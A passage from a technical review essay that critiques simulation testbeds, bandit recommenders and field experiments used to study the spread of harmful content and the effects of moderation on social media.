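| Recognised its own posts | 40.4% | 56.0% |
| Suitability, rated by a language model | 52.4 | 59.4 |

Training made the posts noticeably more realistic, but the evidence that it improved the choice of actions is weak. The model chose the right action 61% of the time before training and 66% after, compared with 36% for random choice. The standard deviations are 20 and 27 points. If they describe the spread across the five runs, each average is uncertain by about 10 points, twice the gain. Llama 3, a larger model with no training on tweets, scored 71.9 for suitability, well above the trained model.

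The researchers trained the model on data from X, then tested it on data from Weibo, a Chinese platform, without further training to see whether its skills carried over. Its suitability score rose from 52.1 to 69.9. All three measures in the test are ratings by a language model, so the test does not show that the simulated users behaved like real Weibo users.

The researchers gave the whole simulated population news from the summer of 2022, starting with the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, and tracked average support for anti-abortion legislation. Support fell quickly and then slowly rose. The researchers say this matches the expected course of public opinion, but they don't compare it with a poll or any other measurement. Because they chose news events in order to shift opinion, a shift after each event is weak evidence of realism.

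The opinion score responds slowly because each round it takes 80% of its value from the previous score and 20% from a language model's latest reading of the user. If a user switches from full opposition to full support, the score stays negative for three more rounds. In ten-round runs, which the researchers used in at least some tests, a sudden change looks gradual.

#### A network with few links

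*PolicySim* lists its scale as 1,000 agents, and running time grows roughly in proportion to their number. The sampled network has 924 users and only 302 follow links, so at least 320 users start with no links. Even if everyone reshared everything they saw from the accounts they follow, each active user would activate only about 0.33 others on average, and cascades along these links would die out almost at once.

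Unless users add many links during the run, posts in this simulation must spread mainly through the recommender, which can show any post to any user. The simulation is therefore reasonable for testing a recommender, but not for testing whether harm spreads from one community to another through personal contacts.

### Can a bandit learn from delayed harm?

The platform in *PolicySim* adapts using a contextual bandit, a learning algorithm that repeatedly picks among options, called arms, and observes a reward for each pick. Each arm pairs a user with a post when the bandit controls recommendations, or with a probability that the user's posts get past the platform's filter when it controls exposure.

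One neural network predicts the reward of each arm from a description of the user, the user's recent memories and, where relevant, the post. A second network estimates how much the first has probably underrated the arm, which makes the bandit more likely to try arms it has little data on. The bandit adds the two numbers and picks the arms with the highest totals. Each user's description also incorporates the descriptions of linked accounts, a step called message passing.

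The reward depends on the goal. To encourage conversation across opposing views, it is

½ × |difference in stance| × (weight of the reaction) × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity).

If a supporter and an opponent with stances of 1 and −1 exchange a reply with a weight of 1 and a toxicity of 0.1, the reward is 0.6, and it is zero if the toxicity is 0.25 or more. When the goal is to reduce misinformation, the reward is 1 if the user stops being misinformed and −1 if the user becomes misinformed.

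The algorithm uses only the reward that arrives one round after the action. This is equivalent to a discount factor of zero, so harm that arrives in the second round or later has no weight. The reward also excludes harm to other people. If a post misleads one user, who then misleads ten others, the bandit gets a reward of only −1 for the choice that started it.

Message passing does not solve this problem, because the reward still leaves out what happens to a user's contacts after the bandit acts. It only gives the bandit information about those contacts beforehand, which could help it predict the user's own reaction.

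A bandit could still handle delayed harm if the platform scored each decision only after the harm reports came in. The platform would need to know which decision caused which harm, the attribution problem that Hiremath's simulator solves by looking up the answer. It would also have to keep making decisions while it waited. At one decision per round and a delay of 50 rounds, it would make 50 more before learning anything from the first. Alternatively, the platform could base the reward on an early sign that reliably predicts the harm, such as a post reaching vulnerable users.

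#### Results, and a side effect

In the misinformation test, 20% of users began by posting a false claim about gun registration. Without intervention, 40% of users ended up misinformed. The bandit reduced this to 24%. A much simpler bandit, which usually picks the option that has worked best so far and sometimes a random one, reduced it to 26%. If these totals include the 20% who first posted the claim, the two bandits cut its further spread from 20 percentage points to 4 and 6 points. The harm here is immediate, so the result provides little evidence about delayed harm.

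When the goal was conversation across opposing views, the share of interactions between people who disagreed rose from 4% to 56%, and toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. The spread of opinions went from 0.47 to 0.48, yet the researchers argue, strangely, that a smaller spread shows greater diversity of viewpoints.

The average stance also moved from 0.01 to 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, toward support for anti-abortion legislation, a large change that they don't comment on. The goal did not include changing anyone's mind about abortion, and a company that deployed this system might shift its users' politics without noticing. Unlike the far-sighted recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans studied, a bandit gains nothing later from changing opinions, so the shift was a by-product of maximising reward one round ahead. This is a reason to track opinions in any such test, whatever the algorithm optimises.

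### The same conversation with and without a warning

*Evaluating Online Moderation via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) presents COSMOS, a simulator that runs each conversation with and without moderation. Its 30 simulated users run on a language model without the usual safety training, so that they can be abusive. Their personality profiles come from Reddit data and their demographic details from a US survey.

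At each of 50 steps, every user either writes a post or comments on an existing one. COSMOS generates each text twice, once showing the user the unmoderated conversation and once showing the conversation as it has developed under moderation. If the text in the moderated version scores above 0.6 for toxicity, the platform sends the user a warning, which enters their memory in that version only. Both versions use the same random seed, so their texts stay identical until a warning or a changed post makes the inputs differ.

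The design separates a warning's effect on the agent who receives it from its effect on others. In one example, Agent 19 gets a warning for a toxic post about gay marriage and later writes a milder reply. Agent 6 responds to that reply and is milder too, although it never received a warning and was affected only through the conversation.

#### How far do the effects travel?

Toxic texts tended to get toxic replies, with a correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of a text and that of its replies. This could be contagion, but an argument about abortion would produce angry posts and replies even if nobody influenced anybody. Fidone and colleagues got better evidence from a separate test, in which they grouped the five most toxic users with the least toxic one. All six became more toxic than they had been in the full population.

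The paired runs could settle the question directly. The researchers could take only the texts by users who never got a warning and compare the two versions. Their main results combine these texts with those of the warned users:

| Intervention | Average change in total toxicity | Range over five runs | Content lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same warning for everyone | −2% | −6% to +5% | 0% |
| Warning tailored to the user, free choice of tone | −8% | −11% to 0% | 0% |
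| Ban after more than one violation | −53% | −58% to −45% | 45% |
| Ban after more than eight violations | −6% | −8% to −4% | 4% |

The tailored warnings did better than the standard one in every run, but the gains were small. Two other kinds of tailored warning, empathetic and stern, lowered toxicity by only about 3% and 2%. The strictest ban halved total toxicity by silencing people, and on the most likely reading, 27 of the 45 percentage points of lost content were harmless.

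Chance may explain part of the small changes. The same seed gives the same text only when the inputs are the same. If one word in a conversation differs, even for a reason unrelated to moderation, the model may generate different replies from then on. The researchers could measure this noise by adding an irrelevant message, such as a maintenance notice, to the users' memories and recording how much toxicity changes.

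The paired design also holds too much constant. The moderated version copies who replies to whom from the unmoderated one, except for banned users and the threads that vanish with them. A warning can therefore change what people write in a thread, but not how many join it. Angry posts often attract more replies than calm ones, so moderation on a real platform might reduce the number of replies as well as their anger. To capture this, simulated users would have to read the text before deciding whether to reply.

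COSMOS tests immediate moderation of immediate harm, since it scores toxicity as soon as the user writes. Its method would also suit delayed harm well. If both versions of the simulation ran for 50 more steps, the difference between them would include late harm to everyone further down the thread. With a rule-based cascade, both versions could use the same random draws, which would remove the noise from the comparison.

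### Fact-checking among simulated users

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small social network to compare fact-checking methods. The network starts with 50 users run by a language model and gains up to two more at each of 40 steps. The users read a feed in which one post in ten is a false story collected by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Under third-party checking, a separate language model reviews five posts per step and removes those it judges false with at least 90% confidence. Under community checking, users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A hybrid version combines the two methods.

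Liu and colleagues first tested whether simulated users resemble people. They surveyed 204 Americans, gave each one a simulated counterpart with the same background and values, and showed both groups 30 posts. Likes and comments did not differ significantly between the groups, but people shared more (p = 0.04). The researchers take this as support for the simulation's realism, though the difference was in sharing, the action that produces cascades. The test also compares averages across all 204 people, so it can't show that any simulated user behaves like the person it copies.

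According to the abstract, the fact-checking strategies reduce the spread of false content and increase engagement. The engagement counts don't match this. The table gives average likes, comments and shares per false post, calculated from the published totals, with the figures for true posts in brackets.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 3.5 (17) | 0.2 (0.8) | 0.9 (3) |
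| Community | 3.0 (25) | 0.7 (2.6) | 0 (4) |
| Third party | 17.5 (38) | 8.3 (17) | 9.7 (41) |
| Hybrid | 9.4 (35) | 5.0 (16) | 0.3 (43) |

Engagement with false posts was about five times as high with third-party checking as with no checking for DeepSeek users, and more than ten times as high for GPT-4o and Claude users. For DeepSeek and GPT-4o users, engagement with false posts also grew faster than engagement with true posts. Engagement with false posts was lower than with no checking only for Claude users with hybrid or community checking and, slightly, for DeepSeek users with community checking.

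Fact-checking probably did not cause the rise in engagement. When Claude simulated the users, the third-party checker correctly identified no false posts (zero precision and recall), yet engagement with true posts still rose from 3 to 41 per post. The instructions are a likelier cause, because each condition used a different prompt. Only the users with no checking were told to act on their interests and beliefs and to share surprising information if they liked. That wording should raise engagement, but those users engaged least, so its effect is unclear. A cleaner experiment would give all users the same prompt and change only the labels and removals.

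Under third-party checking, the simulated users at first interacted more with false posts than with true ones. This later reversed, fully for Claude but only partly for DeepSeek. Some delay is expected in this design because the checker prioritizes posts that already have a lot of engagement and can review only about half of the roughly ten new posts per step. A false post may therefore finish spreading before it is checked.

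In these simulations, though, false posts hardly spread. Without any checking, users shared the 42 to 50 false posts at most twice in total, and Liu and colleagues note that false news did not travel faster than true news, contrary to what researchers have found on real networks. The models probably recognise many false stories and avoid them. If simulated users don't start cascades, a safeguard against cascades has nothing to stop, so a low count of shares is little evidence of whether the safeguard works.

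### The number of users changes the answer

These simulated populations are all small, and Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) found in *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* that population size can reverse a result. They simulated a town's mayoral election in which voters used a real installation of the social network Mastodon and answered a survey every half hour for one simulated day. In one version, a single voter spread disinformation to win support for a candidate.

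Among 20 agents, the leading candidate's advantage disappeared within about five steps, whereas among 100 agents the vote was much the same as without the manipulator. Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that the larger population diluted the manipulator's influence, since one manipulator is 5% of 20 agents but 1% of 100. They appear to have run each setting only once, and the smaller elections fluctuated more, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Running each setting several times, and also testing five manipulators among 100 agents, would show whether the share or the number of manipulators matters.

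The same question applies to harm that spreads. COSMOS has 30 users, so a sensitive region of a fifth of them would contain only six, too few to tell whether an outbreak was contained or died out by chance. The populations are small because language-model users are expensive to run. Wang and colleagues' rule-based users cost almost nothing to run, but someone chose in advance whether they react positively or negatively to a false rumour and to its correction.

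## How results are argued to carry over to real platforms

In simulation, Hiremath's safeguard cut the peak of a repeated cascade by two thirds. A reader could conclude that it would do the same on a real platform, that it would shrink repeats there by some unknown amount, or only that a record of past harm can prevent repeats in principle. All three are claims of transfer, meaning that a testbed result also holds on a real platform, but the first needs far more evidence than the last. The table lists the five main ways researchers argue for transfer, from weakest to strongest.

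| Argument | What it has to show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Structural analogy | Each part of the testbed has a counterpart that behaves the same way | The counterpart exists but behaves differently |
| Fit to logged data | Real records determine the simulation's parameters | The records miss the process that matters, or small errors grow |
| Matching real cascades | Simulated cascades resemble real ones | A different mechanism produces the same resemblance |
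| Offline counterfactual | Past decisions reveal what another policy would have caused | The platform never made similar decisions, or users affect each other |
| Field experiment | A randomly assigned change on the platform alters the outcome | The experiment covers the wrong change, place or harm |

### Structural analogy

Hiremath argues by analogy. Active nodes represent the users a post has reached, the sensitive region represents a high-risk community or topic, and the stimulus represents a post or a group of similar posts. The starting state represents a snapshot of the profile and session data that a recommender uses to pick posts. These analogies are plausible, but Hiremath offers no data to support them and leaves validation in real routing or allocation systems to future work.

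The pairing for the starting state is the weakest. Hiremath notes that the replay test matches only the data the recommender uses, not the hidden state of users or the platform. Two snapshots of a real platform could look identical even if half the audience had seen the post by the second one. The repeat would then be smaller even without a safeguard, as Cheng and colleagues' Facebook data suggest.

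The analogy also leaves out how long a step lasts. Nobody seems to have published a measured delay between exposure to a post and the harm that follows. The nearest figures are for how long platforms take to remove illegal posts. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the average time from posting to removal in 2024 was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. The estimates are based on an EU database in which platforms report their moderation decisions.

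If Hiremath's 50-step delay represented TikTok's 6 days, each step would last about three hours and the 500-step exposure would last 60 days. If it represented YouTube's 286 days, the exposure would last almost eight years. But YouTube's figure is a poor guide to most harms because 92% of its records concern copyright. YouTube's hate speech removals took 12 days on average.

Some researchers do not claim that their results carry over to real platforms. In *Simulating Toxicity Diffusion with Moderation-Aware SEIZ Models*, Pollacci, Milli and colleagues simulate 500 users on a random network. Each user is susceptible to toxic behaviour, exposed to it, "infected" (spreading it) or sceptical of it. A simple moderator returns some infected users to the susceptible state at each step. Without moderation, 223 users stayed infected. Under the stronger of two moderation settings, no users were infected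 by step 24 and all 500 ended up sceptical. This outcome was likely from the start because the rules give sceptics no way to leave that state. Pollacci and colleagues say their results reflect the chosen rules and "do not estimate real-platform policy effects".

A second version of their model shows why that caution is necessary. In it, the moderator counts a message as toxic only if it scores above a threshold, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 left 48 to 75 more users infected near the end. But the same threshold determines which messages are contagious, so in this model, a platform that relaxed its definition of toxicity would also stop some insults from infecting other users.

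#### What an analogy can support

A testbed that can't predict how large an effect will be on a real platform can still refute a general claim, because one counterexample is enough. For example, the agents in *SafeLife* caused damage that their reward ignored, which counts against the claim that capable agents avoid such damage. A counterexample is especially convincing when the testbed is easier than the platform. Hiremath's simulator gives a method the exact list of nodes that were active when the harm happened, so a safeguard that failed even with this information would be unlikely to work without it.

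A testbed can also isolate a mechanism, as Hiremath did by switching off only the reweighting during the replay. But the analogy cannot show whether the same mechanism would have much effect among real users.

### Fit to logged data

Truong and colleagues also used the removal times in a simulation. Their simulated users post, reshare from their feeds or do nothing, on a network of 10,006 Twitter accounts with about 180 followers each. An illegal post is still up after time t with probability e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average removal time. When τ is 6 days, an illegal post that is still up has about a 15% chance of being removed each day.

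When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut the amount of illegal content in feeds, its reach and its views by 95% to 100% compared with no removal. When removal took one day, reach and views fell by only about 60%. When it took more than 46 days, it had almost no effect on the amount of illegal content in circulation.

The removal times, the network and users' activity levels come from data. Truong and colleagues assumed that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones, that posts spread only along follower links, and that users don't change how they post when removal speeds up. They did not compare the simulated views with real ones. The finding that faster removal reduces exposure hardly depends on these assumptions, but the thresholds of nine hours and 46 days do depend on them, because they vary with how quickly a simulated post spreads.

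#### How a small error grows

Cascades can magnify a calibration error, which is a wrong parameter estimate. When the branching factor m is below 1, the average cascade size is 1/(1 − m). If a researcher estimates m at 0.90 and the true value is 0.95, the simulation predicts an average of 10 users per cascade when the platform's average is 20, so an error of about 5% in m halves the predicted size.

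Errors this large are hard to avoid. Even with perfect records of who activated whom for 1,440 active users, and with reshares independent of one another, an estimate of m would have a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. An estimate of 0.90 would be compatible with average cascades of 7 to 20 users. On real platforms, a few accounts cause much of the spread, which widens the margin.

The error can also change which safeguard looks better. Suppose safeguard A lowers the branching factor m by 10%, and safeguard B halves the number of users who start cascades, which halves the total spread whatever m is. At m = 0.90, A lowers m to 0.81 and shrinks the average cascade by 47%, so B is slightly better. At m = 0.95, A shrinks it by 66% and is clearly better.

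### Sensitivity analysis

Instead of defending a single estimate, researchers can run the simulation over a range of values and measure how much the conclusion depends on each one. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, do this for systems whose decisions change the people they later judge. A bank that rejects an applicant, for example, may cause the applicant's credit score to fall, which makes the next rejection more likely. The method has three steps:

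1. The developer lists the design choices and the uncertain facts about the world, with a set of possible values for each. In the loan example, these include the bank's lending rule and how far a default lowers a credit score.
2. The tool simulates each combination repeatedly until the average unfairness settles. The loan example had 768 combinations and needed 6,844 runs.
3. A regression predicts unfairness from the values and from pairs of values. It gives the share of the variation in unfairness that each one explains.

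In the loan example, the choice of lending rule explained 77% of the variation, while the effect of a default on credit scores explained only 1.4%. A developer could therefore use a rough estimate of the effect of a default and concentrate on the lending rule. By contrast, in a simulation of predictive policing, the share of crimes that police discover outside the predicted hotspots explained 69% of the variation. This share is a fact about the world, so someone would have to measure it before relying on the simulation.

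Simulating every combination is slow, so She and colleagues also tried a sample that includes every pair of values at least once. For loans, this cut the number of combinations to 33 and the time from 2.3 hours to 6 minutes, with a similar ranking of the most important factors.

She and colleagues argue that a simulated environment can be useful without being accurate, because the aim is to identify which choices and uncertainties matter. I think they are right. They did not check their simulations against the real world, which they say would be extremely challenging and ethically questionable. Instead, they show that two of their three examples agree with earlier analyses. But they based their simulated environments partly on those analyses, so the agreement is weak evidence.

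The ranking also depends on the ranges the developer enters. Suppose k users start cascades in a network with branching factor m, so the total spread is k/(1 − m). If the developer tries 5 and 10 for k and 0.5 and 0.6 for m, k explains about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the spread. If the values for m are 0.85 and 0.95 instead, m explains 72%. A developer who wrongly believed that m was near 0.5 would conclude that m hardly mattered.

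Hiremath varied how strongly scars limit spread and how quickly they form, but both are the platform's own settings. A sensitivity analysis like the one in *FairSense* would also vary the reporting delay, the network's structure and how much users tire of a post they have seen. However, varying parameters can't correct a rule of the wrong kind. If corrective posts annoy people, for example, trying several positive values for their benefit in a testbed like the friction-and-balance study won't show it.

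### Matching real cascades

Simulated cascades that look like real ones are better evidence than fitted parameters, because the comparison tests the simulation's output. But different rules for individuals can produce the same pattern in a population, so reproducing the pattern does not identify the rule. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) make this point in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, a review of 35 simulations of social behaviour whose users run on language models. Many of the simulations had not compared their output with data. By their count, 12 studies relied mainly on comparison with human data, 14 on resemblance to a well-known social pattern and 12 on judgements by people or language models, with some studies in more than one group.

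Larooij and Törnberg judge such simulations by operational validity, meaning whether the output is accurate enough for the model's intended purpose. A simulation can be good enough for practising moderation but useless for predicting how many people a post will reach. When a simulation uses language models, their training data may also include accounts of the events being simulated, which may have helped *PolicySim* reconstruct opinion after the 2022 abortion ruling. Another simulation in the review reproduced the tendency of Reddit users to follow an early like or dislike, but its simulated users did so more than people do, a bias that would exaggerate the spread of a cascade.

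#### Hateful posts on Bluesky

*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) compares simulated cascades with real ones on Bluesky, a social network whose follows and reposts are public. The data run from 1 January to 12 April 2026. Huang used language models to flag hateful posts among the 2,000 most reposted English-language posts, then checked the flagged posts by hand. The main study covers three hateful posts, directed against trans people, Muslims and diversity programmes, and one harmless post about entertainment.

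For each post, Huang collected the accounts that reposted it and the follow links among them. To infer how the post spread, Huang assumed that each account got it from whichever account it followed had most recently reposted it, or directly from the author if it followed no earlier reposter. A language model labelled each account's community, its stance on the topic and its past engagement with hateful content.

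The simulations started from the post's real author and ran on the same accounts and links. In the main version, GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that a user would repost, given the user's profile, the text of the post and how many of the accounts they followed had already reposted it. A random draw with that probability then determined whether the user reposted. Asking the model to play the user didn't work because it refused to share hateful posts.

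Huang compared each simulation with the data on four measures:

- Hostile share is the percentage of reposters who are hostile to the group the post attacks.
- Toxicity clustering is how much more often reposts link users with similar past engagement with hateful content than follow links do.
- Structural virality is the average distance between two users in the cascade. It is about 2 if everyone reposts directly from the author and higher if the post passes along chains.
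- Community crossing is the percentage of reposters outside the author's community.

The table shows the average error across the three hateful posts. Lower is better.

| Simulation | Hostile share | Toxicity clustering | Structural virality | Community crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same repost probability for everyone | 0.67 | 0.039 | 1.06 | 1.99 |
| Probability based on past engagement with hate | 0.69 | 0.014 | 1.06 | 2.01 |
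| Language model, same for all users | 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.57 | 2.04 |
| Language model, profiles but no network information | 1.38 | 0.059 | 0.99 | 1.43 |
| Language model, profiles and network information | 1.00 | 0.079 | 0.73 | 1.89 |

The full language-model version was not the most accurate on any measure. Huang emphasises its breadth, since the rule that did best on toxicity clustering was written to produce that pattern.

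#### Where the simulation and the data diverge

The simulated cascades differ most from the real ones in size. Even if every user reposted everything they saw from accounts they followed, the simulated cascades would reach only 8%, 15% and 24% of the real reposters of the three hateful posts, compared with 87% for the entertainment post. Huang concludes that the hateful posts spread largely through algorithmic feeds. Search and links from other sites would produce the same pattern, so the data don't show which route the posts took.

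The finding is a serious problem for testbeds in which harm spreads only from neighbour to neighbour. A safeguard that slows spread along follow links could have affected at most a quarter of the reposts of these three posts. The finding also explains much of why the hateful cascades look like stars, with 84% to 93% of reposts attributed directly to the author, because the method assigns a repost to the author whenever it can't find another source.

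The agreement on hostile share is weaker evidence than it looks, because each network contains only people who really reposted that post. Huang reports that 98% to 100% of the language-model users who reposted the hateful posts were hostile, compared with 0% for the entertainment post, and attributes the contrast entirely to the content. But at least 97% of the people in each hateful post's network were already hostile, and none were in the entertainment post's network, so picking reposters at random would give nearly the same percentages. A fairer test would include followers who saw the posts and did not repost them, or give both kinds of post to the same users.

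Part of the result is also written into the instructions, which specify that hostile users with a record of engaging with hateful content repost inflammatory posts with probability 0.7 to 0.95. Even so, the simulation got the direction of toxicity clustering wrong for the post about diversity programmes (−0.106, against +0.102 in the real data). The real figure is uncertain because it is based on only 19 links.

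Huang then collected three more hateful posts with more explicit content. This time only 0.9% to 20.4% of reposters were hostile, and the posts travelled in long chains, as the entertainment post had. More than half of the people who reposted one anti-trans post supported trans people, and were presumably condemning it. A testbed that treats every activation as equally harmful would count such condemnation as harm.

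The timing supports one part of Hiremath's analogy. Each of the first three hateful posts got half its reposts within 14 hours, while even TikTok took six days on average to remove illegal posts. If reports of harm are as slow as removals, they arrive too late to stop most of the cascade that caused them, and a platform may only be able to use them to prevent a repeat.

#### Testing moderation on the simulated users

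Huang also used the simulation to compare moderation policies. Removing the 10% of users who engaged most with hate shrank two of the hateful cascades by 7.5% and 12.9%, and the harmless one by 5.7%. Holding posts for six hours prevented 42% of the hateful spread and 13% of the harmless spread.

Warning labels made the post about trans people spread 29% to 48% further but had little effect on the other two hateful posts. Huang calls this consistent with the implied-truth effect, in which people trust unlabelled posts more when other posts carry warnings. That effect does not explain why a labelled post would spread further. A simpler explanation is that the label marks the post as inflammatory, and the model's instructions describe hostile users as liking to repost such material.

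The result held for five wordings of the label in three positions, so it isn't due to one phrase. Such checks are one response to critics of language-model simulations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) agrees that validation is still "nascent" and adopts established methods for validating simulations, with extra checks on whether language-model users behave coherently. It also mentions hybrid simulations, in which fixed rules control some behaviour and a language model controls the rest. These measures can show that a result is unstable, but not that a stable result comes from an instruction common to every run, such as the repost probabilities in Huang's prompt.

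Huang describes the simulation as a tool for generating hypotheses and the policies as untested. This is fair, and a platform could use the warning-label result as a reason to run an experiment.

### Offline counterfactuals

An offline counterfactual estimates what a new policy would have done from decisions the platform has already made, without simulated users. The standard method reweights the log. If the old policy took action a in situation x with probability μ(a|x), and the new one would take it with probability π(a|x), the decision gets the weight

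w = π(a|x) / μ(a|x).

Multiplying each observed harm by its weight w and averaging the results gives an estimate of the harm under the new policy. Suppose a platform chose at random how to promote each post, with an 80% chance of promoting it aggressively and a 20% chance of promoting it conservatively. It promoted 800 posts aggressively, with an average harm of 5, and 200 conservatively, with an average harm of 2. A new policy would promote only 20% of posts aggressively. The aggressive decisions get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the conservative ones a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the estimated harm is (800 × 0.25 × 5 + 200 × 4 × 2)/1,000 = 2.6, compared with 4.4 under the old policy.

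The method requires that the platform chose its actions partly at random, logged the probability of each choice, and at least occasionally took each action the new policy might take. If the platform never promoted a post conservatively, the log contains no information about what would have happened if it had.

Delayed harm is harder to handle because if a harm depends on the last 50 decisions, the run's weight is the product of 50 ratios, and a few runs can dominate the average. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step. If the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a log of 50-step runs is about as informative as a log one-seventh the size. With probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, it is about as informative as a log almost 5 million times smaller. Cascades cause the same problem, since the harm to one user depends on what the platform showed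 to many others.

A researcher can avoid most of this loss by changing only one decision, such as how widely to show a post at the start, and leaving the rest to the old policy. The estimate then covers only the effect of changing that decision. Wang and colleagues' friction-and-balance study describes a comparison on logged data, but the platform that produced the logs never used the study's controls, so the missing-action problem applies in full.

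### Field experiments

Field experiments use neither simulated users nor reweighted logs. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports one on X in Nigeria, with 73,136 users who had engaged at least twice with posts attacking Nigerian ethnic groups. For 20 weeks, users in the treatment group were eligible to be shown ads with a 42-second video of Nigerian celebrities giving a prosocial message.

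The researchers grouped users who often mentioned one another into clusters and randomly assigned each cluster to treatment or control. They then switched each user's assignment with probability 0.18. Some users in each group therefore had contacts who were mostly in the other group, which let the researchers look for effects that spread between people.

Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the treatment group relative to the control group. X delivered an advertisement to only 45.8% of treated users, so the estimated reduction among those who received one was 5.5%. About 75% of the reduction persisted over the four months after the campaign. Total posting fell even more, by 4.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The campaign may have worked largely by making people post less of everything.

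The effect was also concentrated among users who had posted less hate beforehand. For those above the median, the researchers found no significant change.

#### Effects across the network

Untreated users with many treated contacts posted about as much hate as those with few (p = 0.77), so treated users did not seem to influence their contacts. In an independent cascade, when some users share less, their contacts would share less too. But only 3.4% of the accounts that participants reposted were in the experiment, and the accounts they reposted changed by about 78% from month to month, so there was little opportunity for this influence.

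Jahani and colleagues did find an effect when they studied 400 accounts outside the experiment that participants had often reposted. For each additional percentage point of an account's earlier audience in the treatment group, participants reposted 2.9% less of its hate content. People outside the experiment reposted 2.1% less, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.075).

The researchers suggest that X's ranking system showed these accounts' posts to fewer people once engagement fell. They found no sign that treated users had interrupted chains of reposts. If they are right, a testbed with fixed link probabilities cannot reproduce the effect, because the spread depends on a ranking system that responds to everyone's behaviour. Huang's finding that follow links could account for so few of the hateful reposts also supports this explanation.

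The abstract reports that hate reposts fell by more than 50% for the most exposed accounts, while the main text gives an average reduction of roughly 53%. Both figures are extrapolated from a 2.9% reduction per percentage point of treated audience share. A 53% fall would require a treated share of about 18% if the effects add up, or 26% if they compound. The extrapolation assumes that each extra point has the same effect.

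#### What the experiment leaves open

Simulations lack this kind of evidence. The experiment randomly assigned real people, which supports a causal claim, and measured a modest effect on the platform itself. Jahani and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which digital messages typically changed behaviour by 1% to 5%. These results do not refute simulations that predict much larger effects from stronger measures, but a designer could use them to check whether simulated users respond to a mild message by a similar amount.

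The experiment measures hate posts, which a language model identified, but not what happened to the people they attacked, so it cannot supply the missing estimate of the delay between exposure and harm. It also covers one country and one type of message, and it ran on a ranking system that X can change at any time.

A platform could use the same design to test a record of past harm. It would not have to reintroduce harmful posts, because popular posts often return on their own. The platform could randomly choose clusters of users, use the record to limit the spread of previously harmful posts among them, and keep its usual moderation for everyone else. When a harmful post came back, the difference between the two groups would show how much the record reduced the second cascade.
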